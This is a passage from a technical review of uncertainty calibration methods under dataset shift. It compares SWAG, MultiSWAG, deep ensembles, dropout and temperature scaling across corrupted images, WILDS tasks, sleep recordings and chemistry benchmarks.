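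Ensembles also had mixed results in that study. Averaging five linear layers gave a partial improvement at medium cloud, but for one encoder it lowered ECE by 0.026 at strength 3 and raised it by 0.027 at strength 5. These ensembles were much weaker than those of 2019 because all five members used the same fixed encoder. The training loss of a linear layer also has no separate local minima, so different random starts lead toward the same solution and the members' predictions differ little. The result is a reason for caution about ensembles that share a fixed encoder, but it is little evidence about ensembles of whole networks.

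An ensemble's performance also depends on when its members begin training separately. In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) built ensembles from large pretrained transformers. On ImageNet, ensembles whose members were both pretrained and fine-tuned separately did better than those whose members separated only at fine-tuning. Most users cannot afford to repeat the pretraining, so they would get only the smaller gain.

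Tran and colleagues also compared ensembling with using a bigger model. Each step up in model size required about four times as much computation, and the larger single model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones. Adding ensemble members still improved the models at every size. The larger model's advantage seems to conflict with the 2019 test of doubled width, but the two comparisons used different measures. The one in Plex used ImageNet accuracy and an average over many tasks, so it does not show that the larger model was better calibrated on corrupted images.

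Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, provide the broadest recent evidence that combining ensembling with pretraining improves calibration under shift. They trained 420 models for eight tasks with real shifts, such as new medical scanners, but did not include SWAG or Monte Carlo dropout. With every calibration strategy they tried, ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data for reuse) gave the best calibration overall. The ensemble members came from a pool with several architectures, so they probably differed more from each other than networks that vary only in their random initialization.

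They also found that applying temperature scaling after averaging, as is usually advised, gave better calibration on familiar data, but scaling each member first gave better calibration on shifted data. This is probably because separately scaled members form an underconfident ensemble on familiar data, and the shift then brings its confidence closer to its accuracy.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested a change to temperature scaling in which they added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used to fit the temperature. The number of photographs was about 10% of the size of the validation set. For single models, this improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks but sometimes worsened it on familiar data. For ensembles, it often worsened calibration on both shifted and familiar data.

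## Testing SWAG and ensembles of SWAG on corrupted images

Ovadia and colleagues left SWAG out of their 2019 benchmark. Two later studies tested it on the same kind of corrupted images, together with MultiSWAG, an ensemble of separately trained SWAG models. In both, MultiSWAG has a lower NLL than a deep ensemble on heavily corrupted images, but the two studies' results differ on lightly corrupted ones.

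### How MultiSWAG works

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, introduced the method under this name, although Maddox and colleagues had already combined three SWAG models in one test on CIFAR-100. The user trains $J$ networks from different random starts, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each, draws $S$ networks from every Gaussian and averages all the predictions:

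$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{JS}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_{js}), \qquad \theta_{js} \sim \mathcal{N}(\bar{\theta}_j, \Sigma_j)$$

With $J = 1$ this is ordinary SWAG. Using the mean $\bar{\theta}_j$ of each Gaussian instead of samples gives MultiSWA, an ensemble of SWA networks that needs just $J$ forward passes.

MultiSWAG is based on the idea that averaging networks helps only when their predictions differ. Two networks from the same region of low loss often make nearly the same predictions, so the second adds little. Networks trained from separate random starts usually settle in different regions, and their predictions differ more. A deep ensemble uses one network from each of several regions, while SWAG samples many networks from one region. Wilson and Izmailov expected most of the gain to come from adding regions and the rest from sampling within each.

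### Ten models per method on corrupted CIFAR-10

Wilson and Izmailov used the corruptions from the 2019 benchmark, but replaced frost with Gaussian blur because they had trouble generating the frost images. They trained PreResNet-20 networks with the settings that Maddox and colleagues had used for the much deeper PreResNet-164, and drew 20 networks from each SWAG model. For every corruption, they plotted NLL against the number of independently trained models, then compared the methods at ten models each.

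On heavily corrupted images, MultiSWAG had a clearly lower NLL than the deep ensemble, even with many models. On lightly corrupted images, its NLL was lower mainly when there were few models. The trends were similar for noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. With ten models, MultiSWAG also had a lower ECE than the ensemble at the higher corruption strengths. The paper gives these results only as plots, so the exact margins are unknown.

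MultiSWA, the ensemble of SWA networks that was missing from the original SWAG paper, also beat the deep ensemble, though by less than MultiSWAG. Some of MultiSWAG's advantage therefore comes from averaging weights, which adds no computation at prediction time.

Wilson and Izmailov gave each method ten training runs, but MultiSWAG made 200 forward passes per image at prediction time and the ensemble made ten. Each of the 200 sampled networks also needs its own batch-norm statistics. They acknowledge that MultiSWAG takes more computation and suggest MultiSWA for users who don't have enough. The comparison with MultiSWAG is fair for someone who can train only ten networks but can wait for predictions. For someone limited to ten passes per image, only the comparison with MultiSWA is relevant.

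Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, compared the prediction time and storage of a deep ensemble and MultiSWAG on a WideResNet. An ensemble of five took 3.8 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set and used 55 megabytes of storage, while a MultiSWAG of five took 114 seconds and used 2,200 megabytes. When the five networks were already trained, fitting the Gaussians took almost two more hours because SWAG had to continue training to collect its snapshots. MultiSWAG avoids this extra training only if the snapshots come from epochs that the ensemble would have run anyway.

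### Results from clean images to the strongest corruption

Seligmann and colleagues published exact figures for clean CIFAR-10 images and for corruption levels 1, 3 and 5. They trained a ResNet-20 for 300 epochs, and the methods that sample networks used 50 samples at test time. Their ensembles generally had five members. The network used filter response normalization instead of batch normalization, so it had no stored statistics to update for each sampled network. The study did not include temperature scaling.

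Each cell gives ECE first and NLL second.

| Method | Clean | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.045 / 0.296 | 0.080 / 0.518 | 0.128 / 0.863 | 0.217 / 1.494 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.008 / 0.216 | 0.011 / 0.400 | 0.047 / 0.733 | 0.141 / 1.312 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 0.031 / 0.186 | 0.028 / 0.335 | 0.011 / 0.594 | 0.069 / 1.063 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.010 / 0.174 | 0.014 / 0.305 | 0.027 / 0.518 | 0.075 / 0.937 |
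| SWAG | 0.042 / 0.250 | 0.047 / 0.388 | 0.032 / 0.593 | 0.018 / 0.927 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.099 / 0.258 | 0.117 / 0.383 | 0.117 / 0.556 | 0.082 / 0.841 |

On clean images, SWAG is barely better calibrated than the single network, and MultiSWAG's ECE is more than twice as high as the single network's. The deep ensemble has the lowest NLL on clean images and at corruption levels 1 and 3. At level 5, SWAG has by far the lowest ECE and MultiSWAG has the lowest NLL.

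At corruption level 5, SWAG's NLL of 0.927 is effectively tied with the ensemble's 0.937, since the 95% margins are 0.025 and 0.036. MultiSWAG's NLL is lower than the ensemble's by much more than these margins. MultiSWAG and the ensemble have almost the same accuracy at that level (0.728 and 0.733), so the lower NLL must come from better predicted probabilities.

Dropout did unusually badly under strong corruption. Its accuracy at level 5 was 0.629, compared with 0.689 for the single network. In the 2026 repeat of the 2019 benchmark, dropout had been slightly more accurate than a single network.

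### How low confidence comes to fit

SWAG's ECE unexpectedly falls as the images become more corrupted. The reason can be seen in the signed ECE, which is accuracy minus average confidence. Subtracting signed ECE from the published accuracy gives each method's average confidence. The next table lists accuracy first and average confidence second.

| Method | Clean | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
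| Single network | 0.925 / 0.970 | 0.872 / 0.952 | 0.805 / 0.933 | 0.689 / 0.906 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.927 / 0.920 | 0.872 / 0.876 | 0.777 / 0.824 | 0.629 / 0.770 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 0.941 / 0.910 | 0.890 / 0.864 | 0.805 / 0.805 | 0.666 / 0.735 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.944 / 0.941 | 0.903 / 0.906 | 0.838 / 0.865 | 0.733 / 0.808 |
| SWAG | 0.921 / 0.879 | 0.876 / 0.829 | 0.806 / 0.775 | 0.696 / 0.708 |
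| MultiSWAG | 0.940 / 0.841 | 0.900 / 0.783 | 0.839 / 0.722 | 0.728 / 0.646 |

SWAG is underconfident on clean images, with confidence 0.042 below accuracy. Between clean images and corruption level 5, its accuracy falls by 0.225 but its confidence falls by only 0.171, so the two are nearly equal at level 5. The deep ensemble's confidence also falls less than its accuracy, but because the two are almost equal on clean images, its confidence ends 0.075 above its accuracy.

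As corruption increases, accuracy falls faster than confidence for every method in the table, and each method is best calibrated near the point where the two are equal. This happens between clean images and level 1 for dropout, at level 3 for the ensemble of dropout networks, and shortly before level 5 for SWAG. MultiSWAG is still underconfident at level 5. A benchmark using only the strongest corruption would therefore rank SWAG first for calibration, and one using only level 3 would favor the dropout ensemble.

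At level 5, the deep ensemble and MultiSWAG have nearly equal ECEs, at 0.075 and 0.082, but the ensemble is overconfident and MultiSWAG is underconfident. Underconfidence is the safer error for someone who needs warning of unreliable predictions. However, MultiSWAG is also underconfident on clean images, where its accuracy is 94% and its average confidence is 84%. A hospital that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore send many that the model had classified correctly.

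### Response to the shift or a convenient offset

A model could have a low ECE on corrupted images even if its confidence didn't change with the corruption. If its confidence were always 0.70, it would look perfectly calibrated wherever its accuracy happened to be 0.70. SWAG's confidence does fall at every corruption level, but part of its good calibration at level 5 was already present on clean images.

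At level 5, SWAG's signed ECE is −0.012 and the deep ensemble's is −0.075, a difference of 0.063. About three fifths of that difference (0.039) was already present on clean images, where SWAG's signed ECE was 0.042 and the ensemble's was 0.003. The remaining 0.024 arose because SWAG's confidence tracked its falling accuracy somewhat better. SWAG's signed ECE is also 0.129 higher than dropout's at level 5, and only 0.035 of that difference was present on clean images.

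Even the remaining 0.024 may partly result from the low starting point. In the two-class example from the previous section, blurring the images lowered the unscaled network's confidence from 0.95 to 0.90. At a temperature of 2, the same change lowers it from 0.81 to 0.75. A less confident model can thus lose more confidence without having better information about the image.

The obvious control is to raise the deep ensemble's temperature until it is as underconfident as SWAG on clean images, then test both on corrupted ones. Seligmann and colleagues did not do this, but their figures allow an estimate. If every prediction had the ensemble's average confidence, then by the two-class formula a temperature of about 1.25 would make the ensemble underconfident by 0.042 on clean images. At level 5, the same temperature would lower its confidence from 0.81 to about 0.76 and its overconfidence from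 0.075 to about 0.03. This would remove most of SWAG's lead in calibration, and the ensemble would still be more accurate (0.733 against 0.696). Real predictions have ten classes and widely varying confidence, so only an experiment could measure the effect reliably.

The offset explains less of the result for MultiSWAG. Between clean images and level 5, its accuracy falls by 0.212 and its confidence by 0.195, the closest match in the table. Its confidence is too low throughout, but by a fairly steady amount. A temperature below 1, fitted on clean images, might correct much of this underconfidence and leave a model whose confidence tracks its accuracy well as corruption increases. It could also worsen calibration under strong corruption, as removing underconfidence on clean images did for the newer image models in the previous section.

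Other measurements would also help to separate the two explanations:

- The sampled networks should disagree more on corrupted images than on clean ones, and most of all on images that the model gets wrong.
- Among images at a single corruption level, wrong predictions should have lower confidence than right ones. A uniform reduction in confidence cannot produce this difference.
- If a change to the images leaves accuracy intact, confidence should stay roughly where it was.

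*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) compared a different method of sampling networks with dropout and deep ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-100, and included a similar control, a single network with temperature scaling. At severity 4, the new method had an ECE of 0.148, close to the ensemble's 0.143 and well below dropout's 0.206. But the temperature-scaled network had a lower NLL than the new method at every severity, and was close to it on ECE and the Brier score. The method's advantage over dropout is therefore not clear evidence that averaging over sampled networks helps. The study did not report the same control for SWAG.

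An older result also shows how much conservative predictions alone can improve ECE. *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (2020) proposed a method that deliberately makes conservative predictions and compared it with SWAG, an ensemble of SWA networks and other baselines. On clean CIFAR-10, the method did not improve on some of the baselines. On the more severe corruptions, its ECE was significantly better than that of every baseline, while its NLL and Brier score were generally only comparable or slightly better.

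### Whether a better posterior would be better calibrated

SWAG's low confidence may be justified if the data leave the weights that uncertain. Seligmann and colleagues checked this against published samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow method that would reproduce the exact posterior if it ran long enough. They measured the distance between each method's predicted probabilities and those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on a scale from 0 to 1. On clean images, the distance was 0.107 for MultiSWAG, 0.130 for SWAG and 0.144 for the deep ensemble. At corruption level 5, the distances were 0.228, 0.277 and 0.310, respectively.

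The SWAG methods are thus closer to the reference, which is itself underconfident by 0.068 on clean images. But the reference performs poorly on corrupted images. At level 5, it is overconfident by 0.054, and its accuracy of 0.592 is almost ten percentage points below the single network's. Approximating the posterior more closely therefore does not guarantee good calibration under shift. Seligmann and colleagues also note that critics doubt the reference samples because separate runs of the sampler agree poorly with each other.

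### Why the two studies disagree about MultiSWAG

In Wilson and Izmailov's plots, MultiSWAG outperforms small deep ensembles at every strength of blur. In Seligmann and colleagues' table, MultiSWAG's NLL is worse than the ensemble's at levels 1 and 3, and its ECE is several times higher. Both studies used 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, but with different activation functions, normalization, and numbers of models and samples.

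The most likely cause is that the fitted Gaussians are too wide, which makes the sampled networks disagree too much. The learning rate during snapshot collection affects this width. Normalization may also matter, because recomputing batch-norm statistics can repair some of the damage that random weight changes do to a network. Neither study varied these settings separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

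Other results confirm that SWAG's underconfidence depends on the training recipe. On clean CIFAR-10, Eschenhagen and colleagues found an average confidence of 0.961 for the deep ensemble, 0.951 for SWAG and 0.945 for MultiSWAG. MultiSWAG was 0.016 below the ensemble, whereas the gap was 0.100 in the study by Seligmann and colleagues. In *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025), SWAG hardly changed the single network. ECE was about 0.065 for SWAG and 0.066 for the single network, with the same accuracy and nearly the same loss. The sampled networks must therefore have been almost identical, which left SWAG with no underconfidence to offset the effect of corruption.

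MultiSWAG can still perform poorly on data similar to its training data, even after careful tuning. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, using images, text and molecules. They chose SWAG's learning rate by its log-likelihood on validation data, then built ensembles of up to 20 members. The table shows average ranks among five methods, where 1 is best.

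| Members | Log-likelihood, plain networks | Log-likelihood, SWAG | ECE, plain networks | ECE, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

A single SWAG model is much better than a single plain network, and SWAG keeps a small lead in log-likelihood with five ensemble members. Plain ensembles have better log-likelihood from ten members on and clearly better ECE from five. This agrees with Wilson and Izmailov's finding that MultiSWAG is most useful with few models, at least on clean or lightly corrupted data, and with Rahaman and Thiery's result that averaging well-calibrated models makes the average underconfident. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, combining SWAG models raised underconfidence on clean images from 0.042 to 0.099. Choosing the learning rate by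 the validation score of the whole ensemble might avoid this underconfidence, since Fredsgaard and Schmidt avoided it by choosing the penalty on large weights that way.

Jordahn and colleagues tested on entirely different datasets rather than corrupted images. Ensembles of Bayesian models did slightly better than plain ensembles on those datasets, but often did worse on data similar to the training data.

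### Newer work and larger images

Recent papers have added little to the comparison between MultiSWAG and deep ensembles on corrupted images. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still relies on Wilson and Izmailov's 2020 paper, and describes MultiSWAG as closing much of the gap with deep ensembles. This is weaker than Wilson and Izmailov's finding that MultiSWAG outperformed deep ensembles.

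In *Flat Posterior Does Matter For Bayesian Model Averaging*, Lim, Yeom and colleagues (2024) found that networks sampled from SWAG had lower error, ECE and NLL when they lay in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights change the loss less. Ordinary SWAG training found less flat regions than an optimizer designed to look for flat ones. Their training method, which can be combined with SWAG, seeks flat regions, and they report that it also performs better under dataset shift.

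The results above for SWAG on corrupted images all come from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Eschenhagen and colleagues tested their own method and deep ensembles on corrupted ImageNet, which has larger images, but left out SWAG and MultiSWAG because both needed too much computation and memory.

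## Testing on shifts found in real use

Artificial corruption is weak evidence about how a method will perform on data from real use. One SWAG model had about the same NLL as a deep ensemble on the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In 2023, Seligmann and colleagues ran the same methods on six of the WILDS datasets, which come from real applications. Deep ensembles were far better calibrated than SWAG on the image tasks, but ensembling gave almost no improvement on the text tasks.

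### The six WILDS tasks

| Task | What the model predicts | Network | Seeds | Ensemble members | Accuracy measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area in Africa, from satellite images | ResNet-18 | 5 | 5 | Correlation with true wealth, in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower |
| iWildCam | 182 animal species, from camera-trap photographs | ResNet-50 | 3 | 5 | Macro F1 |
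| FMoW | 62 kinds of building and land use, from satellite images | DenseNet-121 | 5 | 5 | Accuracy in the worst of five world regions |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 genetic treatments, from images of cells | ResNet-50 | 5 | 5 | Accuracy |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | DistilBERT | 5 | 4 | Accuracy in the worst demographic group |
| Amazon | Star rating of a product review | DistilBERT | 6 | 5 | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

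The researchers repeated the training of each single model from different random starting points, called seeds. Macro F1 averages a score over all species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. The score for foxes, for example, combines the share of "fox" labels that are right with the share of foxes that the model finds. DistilBERT is a small transformer pretrained on text.

The shifted iWildCam photographs come from new camera locations, the FMoW images from other years, the RxRx1 images from other experimental batches, and the Amazon reviews from new reviewers. The CivilComments dataset groups comments by the identities they mention, such as Muslim or LGBTQ.

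All the networks except PovertyMap's started from pretrained weights. When a setting needed tuning, the researchers used unshifted validation data and, where WILDS provides it, shifted validation data as well. Ovadia and colleagues had tuned only on unshifted images, so the WILDS results apply better to a user who knows something about the shift in advance. The study left out temperature scaling, as it did on CIFAR-10.

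### Animals, land use and cells

Each cell gives ECE first and NLL second, on the shifted test data.

| Method | iWildCam | FMoW, worst region | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.140 / 1.514 | 0.526 / 5.439 | 0.262 / 7.197 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.138 / 1.461 | 0.520 / 5.400 | 0.288 / 7.503 |
| SWAG | 0.117 / 1.317 | 0.501 / 4.913 | 0.301 / 7.549 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.019 / 1.068 | 0.271 / 3.446 | 0.071 / 5.677 |
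| MultiSWAG | 0.033 / 1.009 | 0.270 / 3.243 | 0.085 / 5.824 |

The ensemble cut the single network's ECE by 86% on iWildCam, 48% in FMoW's worst region and 73% on RxRx1. SWAG cut it by 16% on iWildCam and 5% in FMoW's worst region, but raised it by 15% on RxRx1. SWAG's improvement on iWildCam came from higher accuracy, since it classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly, against the single network's 70.8%, with almost the same average confidence (0.850 against 0.848).

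A model that gave every class the same probability would have an NLL of 4.13 on FMoW and 7.04 on RxRx1. The single network, dropout and SWAG all score worse than that on both tasks, while the deep ensemble and MultiSWAG score better. The ensemble's probabilities are still too high to rely on in FMoW's worst region, where its average confidence is 61% but its accuracy is 34%.

SWAG was overconfident on all three tasks. On clean CIFAR-10 images it had been underconfident, which offset much of the overconfidence that corruption later caused. One possible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning used a very low learning rate (0.00003 on iWildCam), which may have kept the snapshots so close together that the sampled networks hardly differed. The study did not test this.

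Combining SWAG with an ensemble had mixed effects. MultiSWAG had a lower NLL than the deep ensemble on iWildCam and FMoW but a higher one on RxRx1, and its ECE was equal or slightly higher. It had the best macro F1 on iWildCam, at 0.337 against 0.312 for the ensemble and 0.280 for the single network. An ensemble of dropout networks had a lower ECE than both methods on iWildCam (0.014) and FMoW (0.253). These differences are small compared with the gain from using several networks instead of one.

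Much of the miscalibration was present before any shift. On cells from familiar experimental batches, the single network's ECE was 0.232, and the shift raised it by only 0.030. On iWildCam, the ECE was 0.104 for familiar data and 0.140 for new cameras.

The deep ensemble and MultiSWAG rows in the iWildCam table for familiar data seem to be wrong and should not be used. They nearly repeat the results for the new cameras. The ensemble's accuracy is 0.752 in both tables, and its NLL values are 1.067 and 1.068. Single networks reach an accuracy of 0.813 on the familiar data, and averaging five of them is unlikely to lower accuracy by six percentage points. The paper's remark that ensembles are less accurate than single models on this data probably comes from the same error.

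### Wealth estimates with error bars

PovertyMap asks for a number, so confidence in a predicted class has no meaning there. The model instead predicts a probability distribution for the wealth index, and the researchers check how often the true value falls inside its intervals. An 80% interval should contain the true value for 80% of areas. Their measure, the quantile calibration error, averages the gap over ten levels:

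$$\mathrm{QCE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl|p_{\text{obs}}(\rho_m)-\rho_m\bigr|$$

Here $\rho_m$ is the intended coverage, such as 0.8, and $p_{\text{obs}}(\rho_m)$ is the share of true values that the intervals contain. If the 80% intervals contain 30% of the true values, the gap at that level is 0.5. A model whose intervals never contain the true value would score roughly 0.5 overall.

On the shifted data, the single network had a QCE of 0.382 and SWAG had 0.386, a difference well within the margins of error. Dropout had 0.316, the deep ensemble 0.283 and MultiSWAG 0.280. All five were overconfident. Seligmann and colleagues fixed the standard deviation of each network's prediction at 0.1, the value a single network reached when this number was learned in training. The single network's typical error on the shifted data was about 0.5, so its intervals were far too narrow. Averaging several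 networks widens the intervals where the networks disagree.

SWAG's sampled networks seem to have disagreed very little. The researchers calculated the log-likelihood in two ways, by combining the networks separately for each image and by evaluating each network on the whole test set. The two figures are equal if all the networks are identical. They were close for SWAG (−12.55 and −12.62) but far apart for the deep ensemble (−6.13 and −12.11).

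The accuracy results are less informative. The correlation between predicted and true wealth was 0.487 for the single network, 0.473 for SWAG and 0.520 for the ensemble, with margins of about 0.07 to 0.08. Much of that uncertainty arises because each of the five runs used a different split of the data, and some splits were harder than others.

### Text tasks where ensembles hardly helped

The table gives ECE. The Amazon column is for reviews by new reviewers.

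| Method | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, all comments | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.353 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.417 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| SWAG | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.032 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.349 | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.040 |

The deep ensemble does almost the same as a single network on CivilComments and only slightly better on Amazon. Its accuracy is also close to the single network's, at 41.9% compared with 42.0% in the worst group on CivilComments, and 65.9% compared with 65.5% on Amazon.

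SWAG had the lowest worst-group ECE of the methods that need one training run because it was less confident about everything. Its average confidence was lower than the single network's by 0.14 in the worst group and by 0.20 over all comments, where the single network was well calibrated. Overall accuracy also fell from 91.6% to 87.7%, and NLL rose from 0.207 to 0.396. A website that used SWAG to protect one group from overconfident mistakes would get worse probabilities for most of its comments. Even in the worst group, SWAG's NLL was 0.872, higher than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%.

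On Amazon, dropout had the lowest NLL, at 0.789, compared with 0.800 for the ensemble, 0.815 for the single network and 0.840 for SWAG. On CivilComments, dropout raised the worst group's ECE from the single network's 0.353 to 0.417 at a dropout rate of 0.2, and to 0.374 at a rate of 0.01.

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensembles failed because all their members started from the same pretrained weights and ended up near the same solution, but they did not measure how much the members differed. The explanation is also incomplete, because the iWildCam ensembles worked well even though their members shared pretrained weights too, apart from a new last layer. The amount of fine-tuning was similar, with about 97,000 weight updates on iWildCam and 84,000 on CivilComments. The researchers therefore think the task and the architecture also matter. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the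 failure may be specific to that network.

### Batch normalization on slides from another hospital

The researchers also tried Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue slides, but left it out of their main comparison because of a problem with batch normalization. A batch-normalization layer rescales each signal $x$ inside the network:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the current batch of images, but at test time the layer normally uses averages stored during training. If a new hospital's slides are darker or have a different stain, the signals have a different mean, and subtracting the stored mean leaves an offset that was absent from the later layers' inputs during training.

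When Seligmann and colleagues instead used the mean and variance of each test batch, the accuracy gap between familiar and shifted slides disappeared. The large differences between training runs also disappeared, and calibration improved. They showed this for a single network, dropout and a variational method, but not for SWAG or ensembles. They identify the network as ResNet-20 in one part of the paper and DenseNet-121 in another.

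A comparison of methods on Camelyon17 could therefore mostly measure how each one handles normalization. This is a particular risk for SWAG because its usual batch-norm update uses training images, which resets the statistics to those of the training hospitals. Computing the statistics from the test batch avoids this, but works only if the batch is large and varied enough. In a batch of only tumor slides, for example, subtracting the batch's mean could remove part of the signal that identifies a tumor.

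The study used test-batch statistics on iWildCam, FMoW and RxRx1 too, so the errors there might have been larger with stored ones.

### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

The most thorough recent field test of SWAG uses sleep recordings from mice and rats. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label each four-second segment of a recording as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The training data were 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice. Five shifted test sets contained recordings of mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories, and rats. The study included temperature scaling but not Monte Carlo dropout.

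The two networks tested were U-Sleep, which comes from research on human sleep, and CNN-GRU, which combines convolutional layers with a recurrent layer that carries information through time. Single-model results are averages over five training runs, and each ensemble had ten members. The table gives the NLL for U-Sleep first, then for CNN-GRU.

| Method | Familiar mice | Average of five shifted sets |
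|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.186 / 0.161 | 0.481 / 0.423 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.185 / 0.157 | 0.460 / 0.396 |
| SWA | 0.141 / 0.135 | 0.435 / 0.396 |
| SWAG | 0.138 / 0.137 | 0.376 / 0.361 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.142 / 0.141 | 0.299 / 0.347 |
| MultiSWA | 0.133 / 0.133 | 0.315 / 0.382 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.133 / 0.136 | 0.311 / 0.352 |

On familiar mice, SWAG is slightly better than an ensemble of ten networks. The ensemble does better under shift, but SWAG achieves 58% of the ensemble's improvement over a single network with U-Sleep and 82% with CNN-GRU. This is much better than SWAG did on the WILDS image tasks. Temperature scaling helps only a little, as it did on corrupted images.

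Weight averaging alone (SWA) gave nearly all of SWAG's gain on familiar mice but less than half of it on the shifted sets, so sampling from the Gaussian helped under shift. With CNN-GRU, an ensemble of SWA networks did worse under shift than an ordinary ensemble, and adding the sampling removed most of that difference.

The deep ensemble has the best average NLL on the shifted data for both networks, but MultiSWAG has the better average rank, 4.7 against 6.2 among 24 models. A few large losses can dominate average NLL, while ranks count every test set equally, so MultiSWAG was probably a little better on more of the test sets and the ensemble better where losses were high. Sørensen and colleagues drew their ensembles from a pool of only 20 trained models, so the published error margins for ensembles are probably too narrow. Four of the five shifted sets had only four to eight recordings each.

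They also tested using the probabilities to send the most uncertain stretches of a recording to a human expert. Their score is the error rate on the remaining data, averaged over different shares sent to the expert. For U-Sleep, it fell from 0.054 with a single network to 0.041 with SWAG, 0.027 with the ensemble and 0.026 with MultiSWAG. For CNN-GRU, SWAG lowered it only from 0.055 to 0.052, while the ensemble lowered it to 0.036. Temperature scaling left both scores unchanged.

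### Handwriting, molecules and medical images

Other field tests of SWAG gave conflicting results. *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Time-Series Classification for Online Handwriting Recognition with Domain Shift* (Klaß, Lorenz and colleagues, 2022) compared SWAG with ensembles of ten networks at recognizing letters from the motion of a sensor-equipped pen. The data came from 119 right-handed and nine left-handed writers. Networks trained only on right-handed writing were 33% to 50% accurate on left-handed writing, compared with 64% to 90% on right-handed writing.

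With upper- and lowercase letters combined, the ensemble's ECE on left-handed writing was 0.242 when trained only on right-handed writers and 0.067 when the training data included left-handed writers. SWAG's ECE was slightly lower and followed the same pattern. Both methods were also more confident about left-handed writing when they had never trained on it, so disagreement among the networks gave no warning here. Adding left-handed writing to the training data improved calibration far more than choosing SWAG over an ensemble did. The study reports no ECE for a single network.

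SWAG gave no benefit in chemistry. In *MUBen*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2023) used four networks, three of them pretrained, to predict properties of molecules. They split the data so that the test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules. The table gives ECE on Tox21, a set of yes-or-no toxicity tests.

| Method | Network on hand-made features | ChemBERTa | GROVER | Uni-Mol |
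|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.045 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.048 |
| SWAG | 0.044 | 0.059 | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.033 |

SWAG was no better than a single network with any of the four, and with all four its average ECE rank over the eight classification datasets was worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra training steps needed to fit the Gaussian may increase overfitting.

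Temperature scaling did well on Tox21 but raised NLL for all four networks on ToxCast, another toxicity dataset. With Uni-Mol, for example, NLL rose from 0.398 to 0.457 and ECE from 0.102 to 0.146. The researchers attribute this to validation molecules that poorly matched the test molecules.

This study also tested ensembles of ChemBERTa, a pretrained transformer that reads molecules as strings of text. Ensembling fine-tuned ChemBERTa networks lowered NLL from 0.296 to 0.268 on Tox21 and from 0.431 to 0.399 on ToxCast. So despite the DistilBERT failure, pretraining does not always prevent this kind of transformer from benefiting from an ensemble.

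Two studies of medical and computational imaging reached different conclusions about SWAG. In *Estimation and Analysis of Slice Propagation Uncertainty in 3D Anatomy Segmentation* (2024), SWAG was better calibrated than ensembles at outlining organs in 3D scans, but less accurate. A form of dropout that learns its own rate gave the best outlines. In *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging* (2025), which concerns reconstructing images from incomplete or noisy measurements, deep ensembles produced better reconstructions and uncertainty estimates than dropout or the diagonal version of SWAG, but required more computation.

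SWAG training also fails more often on small datasets, which are common in the sciences. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) repeated SWAG training 50 times on random samples from each of five datasets. With 30 training examples, between 58% and 88% of the runs succeeded, depending on the dataset. With 200 examples, at least 94% did. The failed runs either broke down numerically or collected fewer than two snapshots. The paper's main SWAG results exclude these runs, so the results are more favorable than a user with only 30 examples should expect.

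## Calibrating fine-tuned language models

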